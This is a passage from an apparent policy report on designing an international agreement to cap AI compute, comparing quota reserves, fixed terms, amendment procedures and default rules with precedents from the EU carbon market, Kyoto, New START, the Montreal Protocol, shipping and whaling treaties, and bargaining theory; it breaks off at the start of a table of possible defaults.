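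Members of a compute quota agreement could use a similar margin, updating a state's share only when its part of the group's national income had moved by more than 15% from the baseline. In the earlier example, where C's economy grows 5% a year and A's grows 2%, the ratio of C's economy to A's would take almost five years to move that far. National income is also harder to manipulate than a cement plant's output, though governments would still argue over the figures, as they have at the UN.

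### How much to hold back for newcomers

The EU reserves some allowances for new factories, which have no past output on which to base an allocation. In phase 1, each government decided how many to reserve, who could claim them, and whether to sell or cancel any left over.

For phase 3 the EU created a common reserve of 5% of the cap, or about 780 million allowances. New plants could draw on it, as could existing plants that added substantial capacity. But the EU used 300 million of the allowances to fund renewable energy and carbon capture projects. Plants claimed only part of the remaining 480 million, and the rest went to the Market Stability Reserve. The EU took 200 million back out to help start the phase 4 reserve. This new reserve also supplies plants that earn more allowances by raising their output. Up to 200 million allowances left unclaimed by 2030 will return to the Market Stability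 Reserve.

A 5% reserve is enough for the EU because each newcomer is a single plant in a system that began with 10,800. A state would need a much larger share of a global cap. If A, B and C held back five of their 100 units and D arrived with a claim to ten, the reserve would cover half of D's claim. The mackerel states set aside 15.6% and still had too little for three newcomers.

If the unused part went back to the founders, A, B and C, they would gain by setting entry conditions that D could never meet. Cancelling it or keeping it for the next phase would remove that incentive.

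### The 2026 review

On 17 July 2026 the Commission proposed rules for a fifth phase, from 2031 to 2040. The yearly cut to the emissions cap would fall from 4.4% to 3.7%, then to 1.7% from 2036. Keeping the present rate would reduce the cap to zero around 2040, further than EU climate law requires, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The Commission would also halve the reserve's intake rate and let industries now protected by a carbon charge on imports, such as steel and cement, receive some free allowances until 2038 instead of 2034.

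The EU made the proposal under pressure from industry, according to CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). When a phase 1 allowance cost ten cents, few companies had much reason to fight the cap. S&P Global put the price at about €79 on the day of the proposal. A compute cap could likewise face little opposition while it is loose, then come under attack once it forces companies to change their plans.

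From 2031, companies would receive 80% of their free allowances when officials approved their plans to cut emissions, and the other 20% only after they had shown results. This would be worth copying in a compute agreement, which could hold back part of a state's quota until inspectors had confirmed its declarations.

The proposal also specifies what would happen if one of its assumptions failed. The 1.7% rate relies partly on buying international credits from 2036. The Commission would have to report on the credits by January 2033, and if good ones weren't available at a reasonable cost, the yearly cut would be 2.7%. Negotiators who disagree about how fast algorithms will improve could likewise write two schedules for the cap and choose between them later using an agreed test.

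The EU hopes to agree on the reform by the end of March 2027. A leaked compromise in November would give industry further protection, and environmental groups said its concessions could undermine the EU's 2040 climate goals, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

The EU now plans in phases of ten years, which gives companies time to invest, but it still makes changes partway through a phase. It delayed the sale of 900 million allowances during phase 3, and in 2023, during phase 4, it nearly doubled the yearly cut in the cap. Companies therefore can't rely on the published cap staying the same, although the EU has given them some notice of most changes.

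### Courts, majorities and the cost of leaving

The EU could replace national caps because no member state can veto changes to the ETS. Changes need the approval of Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 55% of member states with at least 65% of the population. Poland asked the Court of Justice to overturn the Market Stability Reserve, arguing that it required unanimity. The court rejected the case in 2018, and Poland stayed in the system.

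A state that lost a vote or a court case over its compute quota might simply ignore the result. National authorities can collect fines from companies in the ETS, and these have been at least €100 a tonne since 2008, but no court could make the US or China switch off a data centre. An EU country also can't leave the carbon market without giving up EU membership or persuading the others to change the law. Poland would have to weigh its objections to the reserve against free trade with its neighbours and billions of euros in EU funding, whereas a compute agreement would probably offer its members far less.

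## What happens when commitments end on a fixed date?

The EU can start a new phase of its carbon market by majority vote, so its companies always have a cap. Under most treaties, however, a state has to consent to each new obligation, so a state that dislikes its next quota can refuse it and have no quota once the old one expires. Several countries did this when the Kyoto Protocol's emissions targets ran out at the end of 2012. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. End dates are still very common in international law, and states have sensible reasons for choosing them.

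### Why states agree to short terms

When states sign an agreement, they often can't tell how it will divide the gains. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001) that they can deal with this uncertainty by signing for a short term and renegotiating once they have seen the results. Her model compares one long agreement with two short ones.

Suppose A and B each expect to gain 10 units per term from an agreement. During the first term they discover that one of them will actually gain 16 and the other 4, with even odds on which. Suppose also that both dislike risk, so that a gain of *x* units gives a state a satisfaction of √*x*. Under a permanent agreement, each state's expected satisfaction in the second term is

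½√16 + ½√4 = 3,

the same as it would get from a certain 9 units. If the two renegotiate and go back to 10 each, they avoid the gamble, so renegotiation is worth up to one unit to each of them. If the possible gains were 20 and 0, it would be worth five.

A short term is therefore more attractive when the future is less certain, and less attractive when negotiating is expensive or the members can't learn much from experience. For example, if C's economy slowed after signing, it might be unclear whether its compute quota or a recession was the cause.

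The model assumes that bargaining power stays the same, so the lucky state gives back its windfall at the end of the first term. That assumption is doubtful for compute, because a state that did well in the first term might use its AI to strengthen its economy and army, then demand even better terms. A weaker state could reasonably prefer a permanent share to a second negotiation with a stronger rival.

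### How common are end dates?

Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements from the UN's treaty collection in *The Continent of International Law*. Just over half of the environmental agreements had an end date, as did more than 80% of the economic ones. *Networked Nonproliferation* cites her finding that about half of security treaties have a limited term, averaging five years.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) covers a sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004. One group of researchers judged how uncertain the gains from each agreement were, and a separate group recorded its terms. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and states were more likely to give these an end date.

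A fixed term may also make the first deal easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as those with one. Part of that difference could be because states choose permanent treaties for the hardest problems.

Koremenos goes further and calls a finite term a necessary condition for agreement when uncertainty is high. A sample of concluded treaties can't prove this, because it leaves out failed negotiations. The IMF is also a counterexample. In 1944, when nobody knew what the post-war economy would look like, its founders accepted an open-ended treaty with regular quota reviews.

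### Coffee quotas that expired

In Koremenos's work, the closest precedent for expiring compute quotas is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which limited exports to raise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose output was growing quickly, wanted shares that could change. Limiting the agreement to a few years made it acceptable to both sides.

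The coffee agreement's members changed the division of quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. That is a much bigger shift than the IMF's reviews have produced since 2010. The coffee states had to negotiate new agreements to keep their quotas, whereas the IMF's old quotas continue even if a review fails.

But the coffee quotas ended badly. In July 1989 the members couldn't agree on a new division and suspended the quotas, and coffee prices roughly halved within months. Koremenos treats the end of the cartel as a success, because prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the US had won the Cold War. That may explain why the US let the quotas end, but producers who wanted them to continue lost a lot of income.

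The US and the Soviet Union wanted the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to be permanent, while countries without nuclear weapons were wary of renouncing them forever. They settled on 25 years, followed by a conference to decide on an extension, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent. Koremenos sees this as an example of learning, since some early fears about the treaty had proved groundless. But the countries without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand faster disarmament in return for another renewal.

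In both cases the leading states wanted the commitments to be permanent. They would probably want compute shares to be permanent too, but other states might insist on an end date before signing.

### The threat not to renew

A state may face a penalty for leaving mid-term, but usually not for declining to renew. In the earlier example, A, B and C needed at least 40, 35 and 15 units to stay in an agreement that charged five units for leaving. Without that penalty, their minimums rise to 45, 40 and 20. These add up to 105, so no division of a cap of 100 would satisfy all three at renewal.

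Refusing to renew is riskier than those figures suggest, because everyone's limits would end together. B would insist on at least 40 units if it expected A to keep to its quota after B left, but it might accept far less if it expected A to double its computing power as soon as the agreement lapsed. Expiry therefore gives the most leverage to whichever state can build fastest, which could well be the state whose share the others want to reduce.

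A fixed end date also encourages governments to prepare for expiry. A government that doubts the others will renew may order chips for delivery the day after the term ends, and its rivals may respond by doing the same. The MIRI draft avoids this deadline by having no end date, though its members can still leave.

### Seven years to agree on Kyoto's next targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries emissions targets for 2008 to 2012. The Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) gives the calculation as

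*allowance* = *target percentage* × *emissions in 1990* × 5.

Canada's target was 94%, so for every 100 million tonnes it had emitted in 1990, it could emit 470 million over the five years. A few countries in transition from communism used a different base year.

The Kyoto Protocol's drafters expected that agreeing on the next targets would take time, so they required members to start considering them at least seven years before the first period ended, which meant by the end of 2005. Members started on time, but the Protocol set no deadline for finishing and no targets that would apply if they failed to agree. It also required a country's written consent to any change in its own target, so the others couldn't outvote it. Members adopted the next set of targets in Doha on 8 December 2012, 23 days before the first period ended.

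By then several countries had dropped out. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013) records that Russia and Japan had each written to the UN in December 2010 to say they wouldn't take on targets for a second period. New Zealand also declined a second Kyoto target and chose one under the broader UN climate convention instead. The US had never ratified the Protocol.

Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the decision in December 2011 and said it "formalizes what we have said since 2006", according to IISD (2011), a Canadian research institute. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012 (United Nations, 2011), 16 days before the first commitment period ended.

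The end date affected when Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, but it doesn't explain why. Canada had to give a year's notice by the end of 2011 or face penalties after 2012, according to the SHARES Project's *Canada announces exit from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Canada becoming a climate change renegade?* reports that the government put those penalties at C$14 billion. That figure was probably closer to the cost of buying enough permits to comply than to any fine the UN could have collected. Kyoto's main penalty was to deduct a country's excess emissions, plus another 30%, from its allowance for the next period, but a country that refused a target for that period had no allowance to deduct from.

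If a fixed-term compute agreement punished violations by cutting a state's next quota, a state that planned to leave at the end of the term could exceed its quota in the final year without penalty. To deter this, penalties would have to take effect immediately, for instance through a halt to chip deliveries.

The end date of the Kyoto Protocol's first targets mattered more for Japan than for Canada. Japan met its first target and objected mainly that the US and China had none. Because the targets expired, Japan could drop its own and remain a member. If they had been permanent, it would have had to withdraw openly, as Canada did, and might have hesitated. But permanent targets might also have kept Japan from joining in 1997, when it did not know how fast China's emissions would grow.

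### An amendment that took effect on its last day

The Kyoto Protocol's second commitment period ran from 2013 to 2020. The Doha Amendment needed acceptance from three-quarters of the Protocol's members to become law, which UNFCCC, the UN's climate secretariat, put at 144. Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline for the amendment to take effect that year, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) confirms that the amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

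For eight years, the second set of targets wasn't binding under international law. IISD notes that entry into force made the targets binding and let the Protocol's compliance committee do its full job. The Doha decision had provided for a delay by allowing countries to apply the amendment provisionally and asking the rest to carry out their commitments under national law from January 2013.

This worked well enough for the EU, which had its own climate laws. It would be much less reassuring for compute. If B suspected that A was exceeding a quota that wasn't yet law, B could neither take A to a compliance body nor be sure that A's legislature would ever approve the limit. Members that want fixed terms could require ratification of the next quotas at least a year before the current ones end, leaving time to respond if a legislature refused.

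### Thirteen billion unused permits

Kyoto's first period left a large surplus of emission permits because its 1990 baseline was already out of date when countries signed. Russia and Ukraine could each emit as much as they had in 1990, but their industries had collapsed with the Soviet Union. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss, 2013) reports that by 2012 countries had about 13 billion tonnes of unused permits, including 5.8 billion in Russia and 2.6 billion in Ukraine. According to Carbon Market Watch's *G-77 and China Proposal on the Carry-Over Rules of Kyoto Surplus Units* (2012), estimated demand for them was only 11.5 million tonnes, less than a thousandth of the supply.

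The generous baseline may have been necessary to get the Protocol at all. Once the US refused to ratify, the Protocol couldn't take effect without Russia.

The Protocol also let countries carry unused permits into later periods. Kollmuss explains that if they used all 13 billion, the countries with second-period targets wouldn't have to cut emissions any further until well after 2020. Developing countries therefore wanted strict limits on the surplus. Poland, which had 0.8 billion tonnes of it, kept the EU from agreeing on a position for three years.

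The compromise in Doha kept the right to carry permits over but made them much harder to use:

- A country could use its own old permits only if its emissions exceeded its new allowance.
- It could buy old permits from others only up to 2% of its first-period allowance.
- A country without a second-period target, such as Russia, couldn't sell its old permits to countries with one.

Australia, Japan, Norway and three other countries also promised not to buy any old permits, and EU law already ruled out using them.

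A separate rule prevented a new surplus by capping each country's usable allowance for the eight years at eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010, even if its target allowed more. The table shows the effect, in millions of tonnes, on the countries with the loosest targets.

| Country | Yearly allowance under its target | Average yearly emissions, 2008–2010 | Allowance lost over eight years |
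|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 706.5 | 389.9 | 2,532 |
| Kazakhstan | 342.1 | 255.3 | 695 |
| Belarus | 122.5 | 89.3 | 265 |

Ukraine had offered a target of 76% of its 1990 emissions, which would still have let it emit about 80% more than it recently had. All three countries threatened to withdraw from the second period. In a footnote to the Doha Amendment, Ukraine rejected any limit on the use of its permits, which it called "legitimately acquired sovereign property".

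The right to carry permits over had led governments to regard a temporary allowance as theirs to keep. Expiry still gave the members an opportunity to correct a bad baseline, and they took it. They based the new ceiling on past years, which avoided the ratchet problem. A compute agreement could use a similar ceiling to remove quota that a state had never come close to using.

The ban on Russian permit sales also shows how members can penalize a country for refusing to renew. Russia lost access to most potential buyers because it had no new target. The ban came too late to influence Russia's decision, announced two years earlier, and the permits were worth little anyway because there were so few buyers. The same rule might have had more effect if it had been in the Protocol from the start.

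### Permanent treaty, temporary pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no end date. Each country sets its own climate pledge and must submit a new one every five years, which should be more ambitious than the last. Other members don't have to approve the pledge, so one government's refusal can't delay everyone else's targets as it could under Kyoto.

In the 2025 round, only about a dozen of the 195 members met the February deadline, though about 120 had submitted pledges by the end of the UN climate summit in November. The UN climate secretariat estimated that month that the pledges would bring global emissions in 2035 about 12% below their 2019 level. The UN Environment Programme estimated that limiting warming to 2°C would require a cut of about 35%. China, the largest emitter, pledged to cut its emissions by 7–10% from their peak.

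A late pledge doesn't end the Paris Agreement or anyone else's obligations under it. But the pledges don't have to add up to a global limit, and no rule requires countries to make up the difference if they fall short. Under a compute agreement like this, A, B and C could announce quotas of 60, 45 and 30 units, a total of 135, when the safe total was 100. The mackerel states already set their own quotas in roughly this way.

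The Paris Agreement has no expiry date, but the US has still left it twice. President Trump withdrew the country in 2020, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The treaty's permanence did make it easy to return, because the US could rejoin within weeks and didn't have to negotiate a new agreement.

### What was left of New START

New START limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021, days before the treaty would have expired.

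Its predecessor, START, also expired without a replacement in place, in 2009. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, notes that this left the two countries unable to monitor each other's arsenals for over a year. But both governments wanted a new treaty then, and they signed one within months.

By 2026 New START had lost that support. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would still respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after expiry if the US did the same. Trump called this a good idea but never formally accepted, and when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he called for a new, modernised one. A week later Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the old limits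 as long as the US did.

Relations had already broken down when the treaty expired, as Russia had stopped cooperating three years earlier. A treaty without an end date might not have lasted either. The US withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, though both were of unlimited duration.

The sunset clause still made the limits harder to preserve. Both governments had said they were keeping to them, and without an end date the limits would have remained legally binding until one side withdrew. Because the treaty allowed only one extension, keeping them binding would have required a new agreement, which in the US would probably have needed the Senate's approval. A clause that allowed repeated short extensions would have made it easier to keep the limits in place while the two sides talked.

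Kyoto's targets expired, but the Protocol remained in force, including its rules on measuring and reporting emissions. New START's limits and inspection rights expired together. The Kyoto structure seems better for compute. Quotas could expire every five or ten years, while the duty to declare chips and admit inspectors continued indefinitely. If A, B and C then failed to agree on new quotas, each could at least see what the others were building. Some governments might refuse to admit inspectors once their rivals no longer had limits. A state can also end inspections while a treaty is still in force, as Russia's suspension of New START showed.

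## Who should be able to change the numbers, and by what vote?

The members of a compute agreement could avoid negotiating a new treaty for each change by allowing its numbers to be changed while it is in force. The power to change them could go to the agreement's technical staff, a political council of member governments, or all the members through ratification.

Technical staff can change a number within days of a discovery, but a government that had no say in the change may not feel obliged to respect it. A council needs weeks or months, and its majority may outvote some of the governments that have to comply. Ratification lets every state refuse a change, but can take years.

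States can also consent in advance. If a treaty lets the council cut the cap by up to 10% a year, a legislature that approves the treaty has approved every cut within that range. But it doesn't know which cuts will come, and may later regret having agreed to them.

### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, expert panels assess the science and technology at least every four years but can't change the limits. The member states, which meet every year, can tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty through an "adjustment", which binds all of them without ratification. To control a new chemical, they need an "amendment", which binds only the states that ratify it.

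Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must send members a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The members must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the members.

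Originally, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could block a change together. The 1990 London Amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme, replaced that condition with the two separate majorities.

Applied to compute, the original rule would give the US a veto, because it has more than half of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The newer rule might also give it one. If the leading AI powers voted as one group and the US and China were its only members, a majority would require both. The group would need at least three members for either country to be outvoted.

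In December 1995 the members used an adjustment to lower the ceiling on HCFCs, which were temporary replacements for the more harmful CFCs. A developed country's ceiling had been its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 3.1% of its CFC consumption that year. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* changed the 3.1% to 2.8%. The new figure applied to every member from 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

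The members have often used both routes at one meeting, and the amendments took longer each time.

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | August 1992 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | June 1994 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | November 1999 |
| Kigali, October 2016 | None | January 2019 |

The Kigali Amendment extended the treaty to HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. It needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, so it began without the two largest economies. China accepted it in 2021 and the US in 2022. Members can now tighten the HFC limits by adjustment too.

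Adjustments can also change the factors that convert tonnes of different chemicals into a common unit, much as chips are converted into H100-equivalents. The factors come from scientific measurement, but the members kept the power to change them.

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for changing limits without ratification, but its members have so far adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a major power such as the US would obey a cut it had voted against. Consensus was easier to reach because industry found substitutes for most of the chemicals and a fund helped developing countries pay for them. Each country's limit is also a percentage of its own baseline, so an adjustment doesn't take quota from one country to give it to another.

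### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used to need formal acceptance from two-thirds of a treaty's members before an amendment could take effect. None of the amendments it adopted between 1966 and 1973 to its 1960 safety treaty got enough acceptances, according to IMO's *Conventions*. It then switched to "tacit acceptance", under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough states object.

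Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, two-thirds of the members voting must adopt a change. The IMO explains that members then have at least ten months to object. The change fails if a third of the members object, or if the objectors have at least half of the world's shipping tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except the objectors. If a compute agreement let holders of half the total block a change in the same way, A could block any change alone because it holds 50 of the 100 units.

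This procedure has imposed expensive changes fairly quickly. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002, members called an extra session and in December 2003 agreed to phase out single-hull tankers faster. The final date for many of these ships moved from 2015 to 2010, according to IMO's *Tanker safety*. The change took effect in April 2005, 16 months after the vote.

The US had opted out of an earlier round of tanker rules by declaring in February 2002 that they wouldn't apply to it without its specific approval, according to Marine Link's *U.S. Approval Needed Before Double Hull Requirements Will Apply to Oil Tankers* (2002). The refusal did limited harm because the US already had its own tanker law, though that law differed on acceptable designs and phase-out dates. If the US opted out of a lower compute cap, the cap would no longer cover most of the world's AI computing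 power.

Tacit acceptance can't help a proposal that never passes the first vote. In October 2025 IMO members met to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships pay for emissions above set limits. Wittels (2025), in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*, reports that the US had threatened the framework's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and then proposed requiring countries to opt in. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipping association BIMCO, warns that an opt-in rule could have delayed the framework past the start dates in its text.

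IMO members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, so they never voted on the American proposal, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. They still hadn't adopted the Net-Zero Framework by December 2026, when they approved a weaker text as the basis for more talks (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026).

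### A whaling limit that bound none of the main whalers

The International Whaling Commission can change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but any government can exempt itself. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) gives governments 90 days to object. If one does, the others get at least another 90 days to object too. The change then binds only governments that haven't objected.

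In June 1958 the International Whaling Commission voted to keep the Antarctic limit at 14,500 blue-whale units for the next season instead of letting it rise to 15,000. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. The Netherlands, which had voted against this, objected. Norway, the UK, the Soviet Union and Japan then objected as well, according to *International Whaling Statistics XLIV*.

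The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1959) confirms that the lower catch limit took effect on 29 January 1959, except for the five countries that had objected. The main season had begun three weeks earlier. The five were the only countries with whaling fleets in the Antarctic, so the lower limit did not bind any country likely to exceed it.

Extra time to object is fair to competitors, since none of them has to respect a limit that a rival has rejected. But it also lets one objection lead to others. Suppose the members of a compute agreement cut the cap from 100 units to 90, giving A, B and C quotas of 45, 27 and 18. If A objects and keeps its 50 units, B and C have good reason to object too, and if they do, the cap returns to 100. Other members can try to penalize a member that objects, as the fishing states did with Russia, but A might not need anything they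 could withhold.

The International Whaling Commission could not allocate quotas to fleets, so the five Antarctic whaling nations had to divide the catch themselves. Norway gave notice that it would leave the convention but promised to stay if the five agreed on shares by 30 June 1959, according to Tractatenblad (1959), the Dutch treaty series. The talks failed, and Norway and the Netherlands left. With only three of the five still members, the Commission set no overall limit for the next season (*International Whaling Commission* (2009)).

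In 1962 the five Antarctic whaling countries signed the *Arrangements for the Regulation of Antarctic Pelagic Whaling*, which gave Japan 33% of the catch, Norway 32%, the Soviet Union 20%, the UK 9% and the Netherlands 6%. The Commission could set the total catch at a single meeting, but dividing it took more than three years, and two members left over the dispute.

### Which changes could go to which body

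These procedures are quick for treaties, but most are too slow for changing a training threshold. The table shows how much the effective compute allowed under a fixed threshold would grow between the vote and the date the change took effect, if algorithms made training three or six times as efficient each year.

| Procedure | Time from vote to effect | Gain at threefold a year | Gain at sixfold a year |
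|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling limit without objections | About 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| Montreal adjustment of 1995 | 8 months | 2.1 times | 3.3 times |
| Tacit acceptance under MARPOL | At least 16 months | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| Kigali Amendment | 26.5 months | 11 times | 52 times |

The Montreal Protocol's notice period adds another six months before the vote. At sixfold a year, a threshold would be about eight times too loose by the time an adjustment took effect. Technical staff would therefore need some power to lower the threshold at once. The MIRI draft gives them this power, but lets either the US or China stop the change from lasting beyond thirty days.

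Other changes can wait longer, and some affect the balance between states much more. A compute agreement could divide them like this:

| Change | Who decides | Limit on the power |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate for a type of chip | Technical staff | No state's counted compute may change by more than 2% between council reviews |
| Larger correction, or a new unit | Council | Separate majorities of large and small holders |
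| Emergency cut to the training threshold | Technical staff | Lapses unless the council confirms it |
| Cap, changed by the same percentage for all | Council, with the same two majorities | 10% a year, within a range fixed in the treaty |
| Shares | All members, by ratification | None needed, because each state must consent |
| New member supplied from the reserve | Council | The size of the reserve |
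| New member supplied from existing shares | All members, by ratification | None needed, because each state must consent |

The percentages are illustrative, but the 2% limit should apply to each state's total, not to each correction. Staff could change B's total of 30 units by at most 0.6 units, so the earlier correction that cut it to 27 would go to the council. The limit must also apply to all changes between reviews combined, because five separate cuts of 2% would reduce a count by almost a tenth.

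Cutting every quota by the same percentage still favors states with quota to spare. If C used only 12 of its 20 units, it could vote to cut the cap from 100 to 60 without switching off any chips, while A would have to give up 20 units. Limiting the size of each cut would help, as would requiring a separate majority of large holders.

Shares are the least suitable numbers to delegate. Members could still ratify a formula once and let staff apply it to new data, because they would have consented to the method.

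States will also argue about which procedure applies to a change. In the shipping talks of 2026, several delegations claimed that mandatory payments fell outside the relevant part of MARPOL, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). If they were right, the IMO couldn't use that part's tacit acceptance procedure for the payments. A compute agreement could reduce such disputes by treating any change, whatever its sponsors call it, as a realignment if it affects states' relative quotas by more than the agreed tolerance.

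### Would the US or China give up a veto?

A major power has strong reasons to refuse to let other countries cut its quota by vote. If AI is central to its defence, a cut could weaken it against a rival that had voted for the cut or was secretly exceeding its own quota. The US has kept enough votes to block quota changes at the IMF, which require 85% of the vote, and a compute quota would affect its security far more directly than an IMF quota does.

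American law could also be an obstacle. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that American courts couldn't enforce decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for a pesticide. Among other things, it was concerned about giving law-making power to an international body. Congress could write a delegated range into domestic law, but might not want to.

However, a veto lets one government keep a limit that everyone else knows is out of date. If the training threshold effectively loosens sixfold a year, a single country could let that happen by blocking a change for twelve months. It might do so for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a trade dispute.

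The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that major powers can accept some delegation in a security treaty. Its executive council can recommend technical changes to the lists of chemicals, and these take effect without ratification unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, a conference of all the members decides. In November 2019 the conference added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists, and the change took effect for the US, Russia and China in June 2020. But all three had joined the consensus, and none of them publicly claimed a right to those weapons. They would find it much harder to accept a vote that reduced their lawful computing power.

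Removing the formal veto may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The US had no veto over the shipping framework, but its campaign against the framework helped stop it. A state with most of the world's AI chips could put similar pressure on a compute council, or ignore the vote.

The objection is therefore very strong for shares and deep cuts, where losing a vote could change the balance of power, but weaker for small changes within a range that each state has ratified. If the treaty said the cap couldn't fall below 80 units without ratification, A would know before signing that the council could never reduce A's quota below 40. A might accept the risk of a cut to 40 to stop B from vetoing every cut.

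## What should apply when renegotiation stalls?

The value of a veto over the cap depends on the default limits that apply after a state uses it. If the old cap continues, A can block a cut and keep its 50 units, but if a tighter cap takes over, A has to weigh blocking against the loss. Negotiators therefore bargain with the default rule in mind from the first day, even if they settle in time and the rule never applies.

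### How the default shapes the deal

In 1950 the American mathematician John Nash proposed that two parties would divide the gains from an agreement so as to maximise the product of what each gains over its "threat point", the result it would get without a deal (Demuynck, *Bargaining Solutions*, 2026).

Suppose A, an early leader, and B, a latecomer, can share 100 units of value if they agree on new terms. Value here includes security and money as well as compute. If they would get *a* and *b* without an agreement, A's amount *x* maximises

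(*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*).

The product is largest when the two brackets are equal, so each state gets its default plus half the surplus:

*x* = *a* + ½(100 − *a* − *b*) = 50 + ½(*a* − *b*).

| If talks fail | A's default | B's default | Surplus | A's deal | B's deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms continue | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Limits lapse, and the two are equally strong | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
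| Limits lapse, and A is stronger | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |

The division depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*, which is 30 units in both the first and last rows. Expiry therefore helps the latecomer only if the latecomer can do well relative to the leader without a deal. In the second row, B's default falls from 30 to 20, but B still gains because A's default falls much further.

Nash's solution assumes that the two sides reach a deal. If talks might fail, B has to weigh the better settlement it could get under a lapse between equals against the worse result if talks fail. With probability *p* of failure, B can expect 35 − 5*p* if the old terms continue and 50 − 30*p* under such a lapse, so it should prefer the lapse unless failure is more than 60% likely. A lapse that leaves A stronger gives both states the same deal as before and a worse result if talks fail.

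Continuing the old terms is safer, but it removes most of the pressure to settle. A and B would each gain only 5 units from a deal, compared with 30 if the terms lapsed and the two were equals. A government might well forgo 5 units to avoid a fight with its own legislature.

The defaults can also change. If A builds a chip factory that raises its own default by 10 units and leaves B's unchanged, A's share of the deal rises by 5 units, even if A never leaves the agreement.

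### When one side writes the proposal

The two parties in Nash's model have equal control over the terms. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied what happens when one body makes the only proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. They had American school budgets in mind, where officials want as much money as possible and voters compare the proposed budget with the one that would apply if they rejected it.

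The proposer gains more when the fall-back is worse for the deciding voter. Suppose that voter wants a school budget of 50 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If a rejection would leave the schools with 40, officials can get up to 60 approved. If a rejection would leave the schools with nothing, officials can get up to 100.

Oregon later changed its fall-back. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its levy often had little or nothing to fall back on. From 1987 to 1990, such a district could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with what would happen if they rejected them.

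Whether a lapse helps or hurts B can depend on who writes the text. When the two have equal bargaining power, B gets 35 if the old terms are the default and 50 under a lapse between equals. If A writes a take-it-or-leave-it text, B will accept anything worth at least its default, so the same lapse lowers B's result from 30 to 20 and raises A's from 70 to 80. If B writes the text, the lapse raises its result from 40 to 80.

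These figures exaggerate the danger because states can make counter-offers, which Oregon's voters couldn't. But a chair who circulates a single draft a few hours before expiry has nearly as much power as an Oregon official had. Romer and Rosenthal made a similar point about sunset laws, which American politicians hoped would eliminate outdated programmes. If legislators were unwilling to let a programme end, the threat of a zero budget might help the agency that ran it.

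### Six possible defaults

| Default | Whom it favours | Delay it invites | If the cap is already too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
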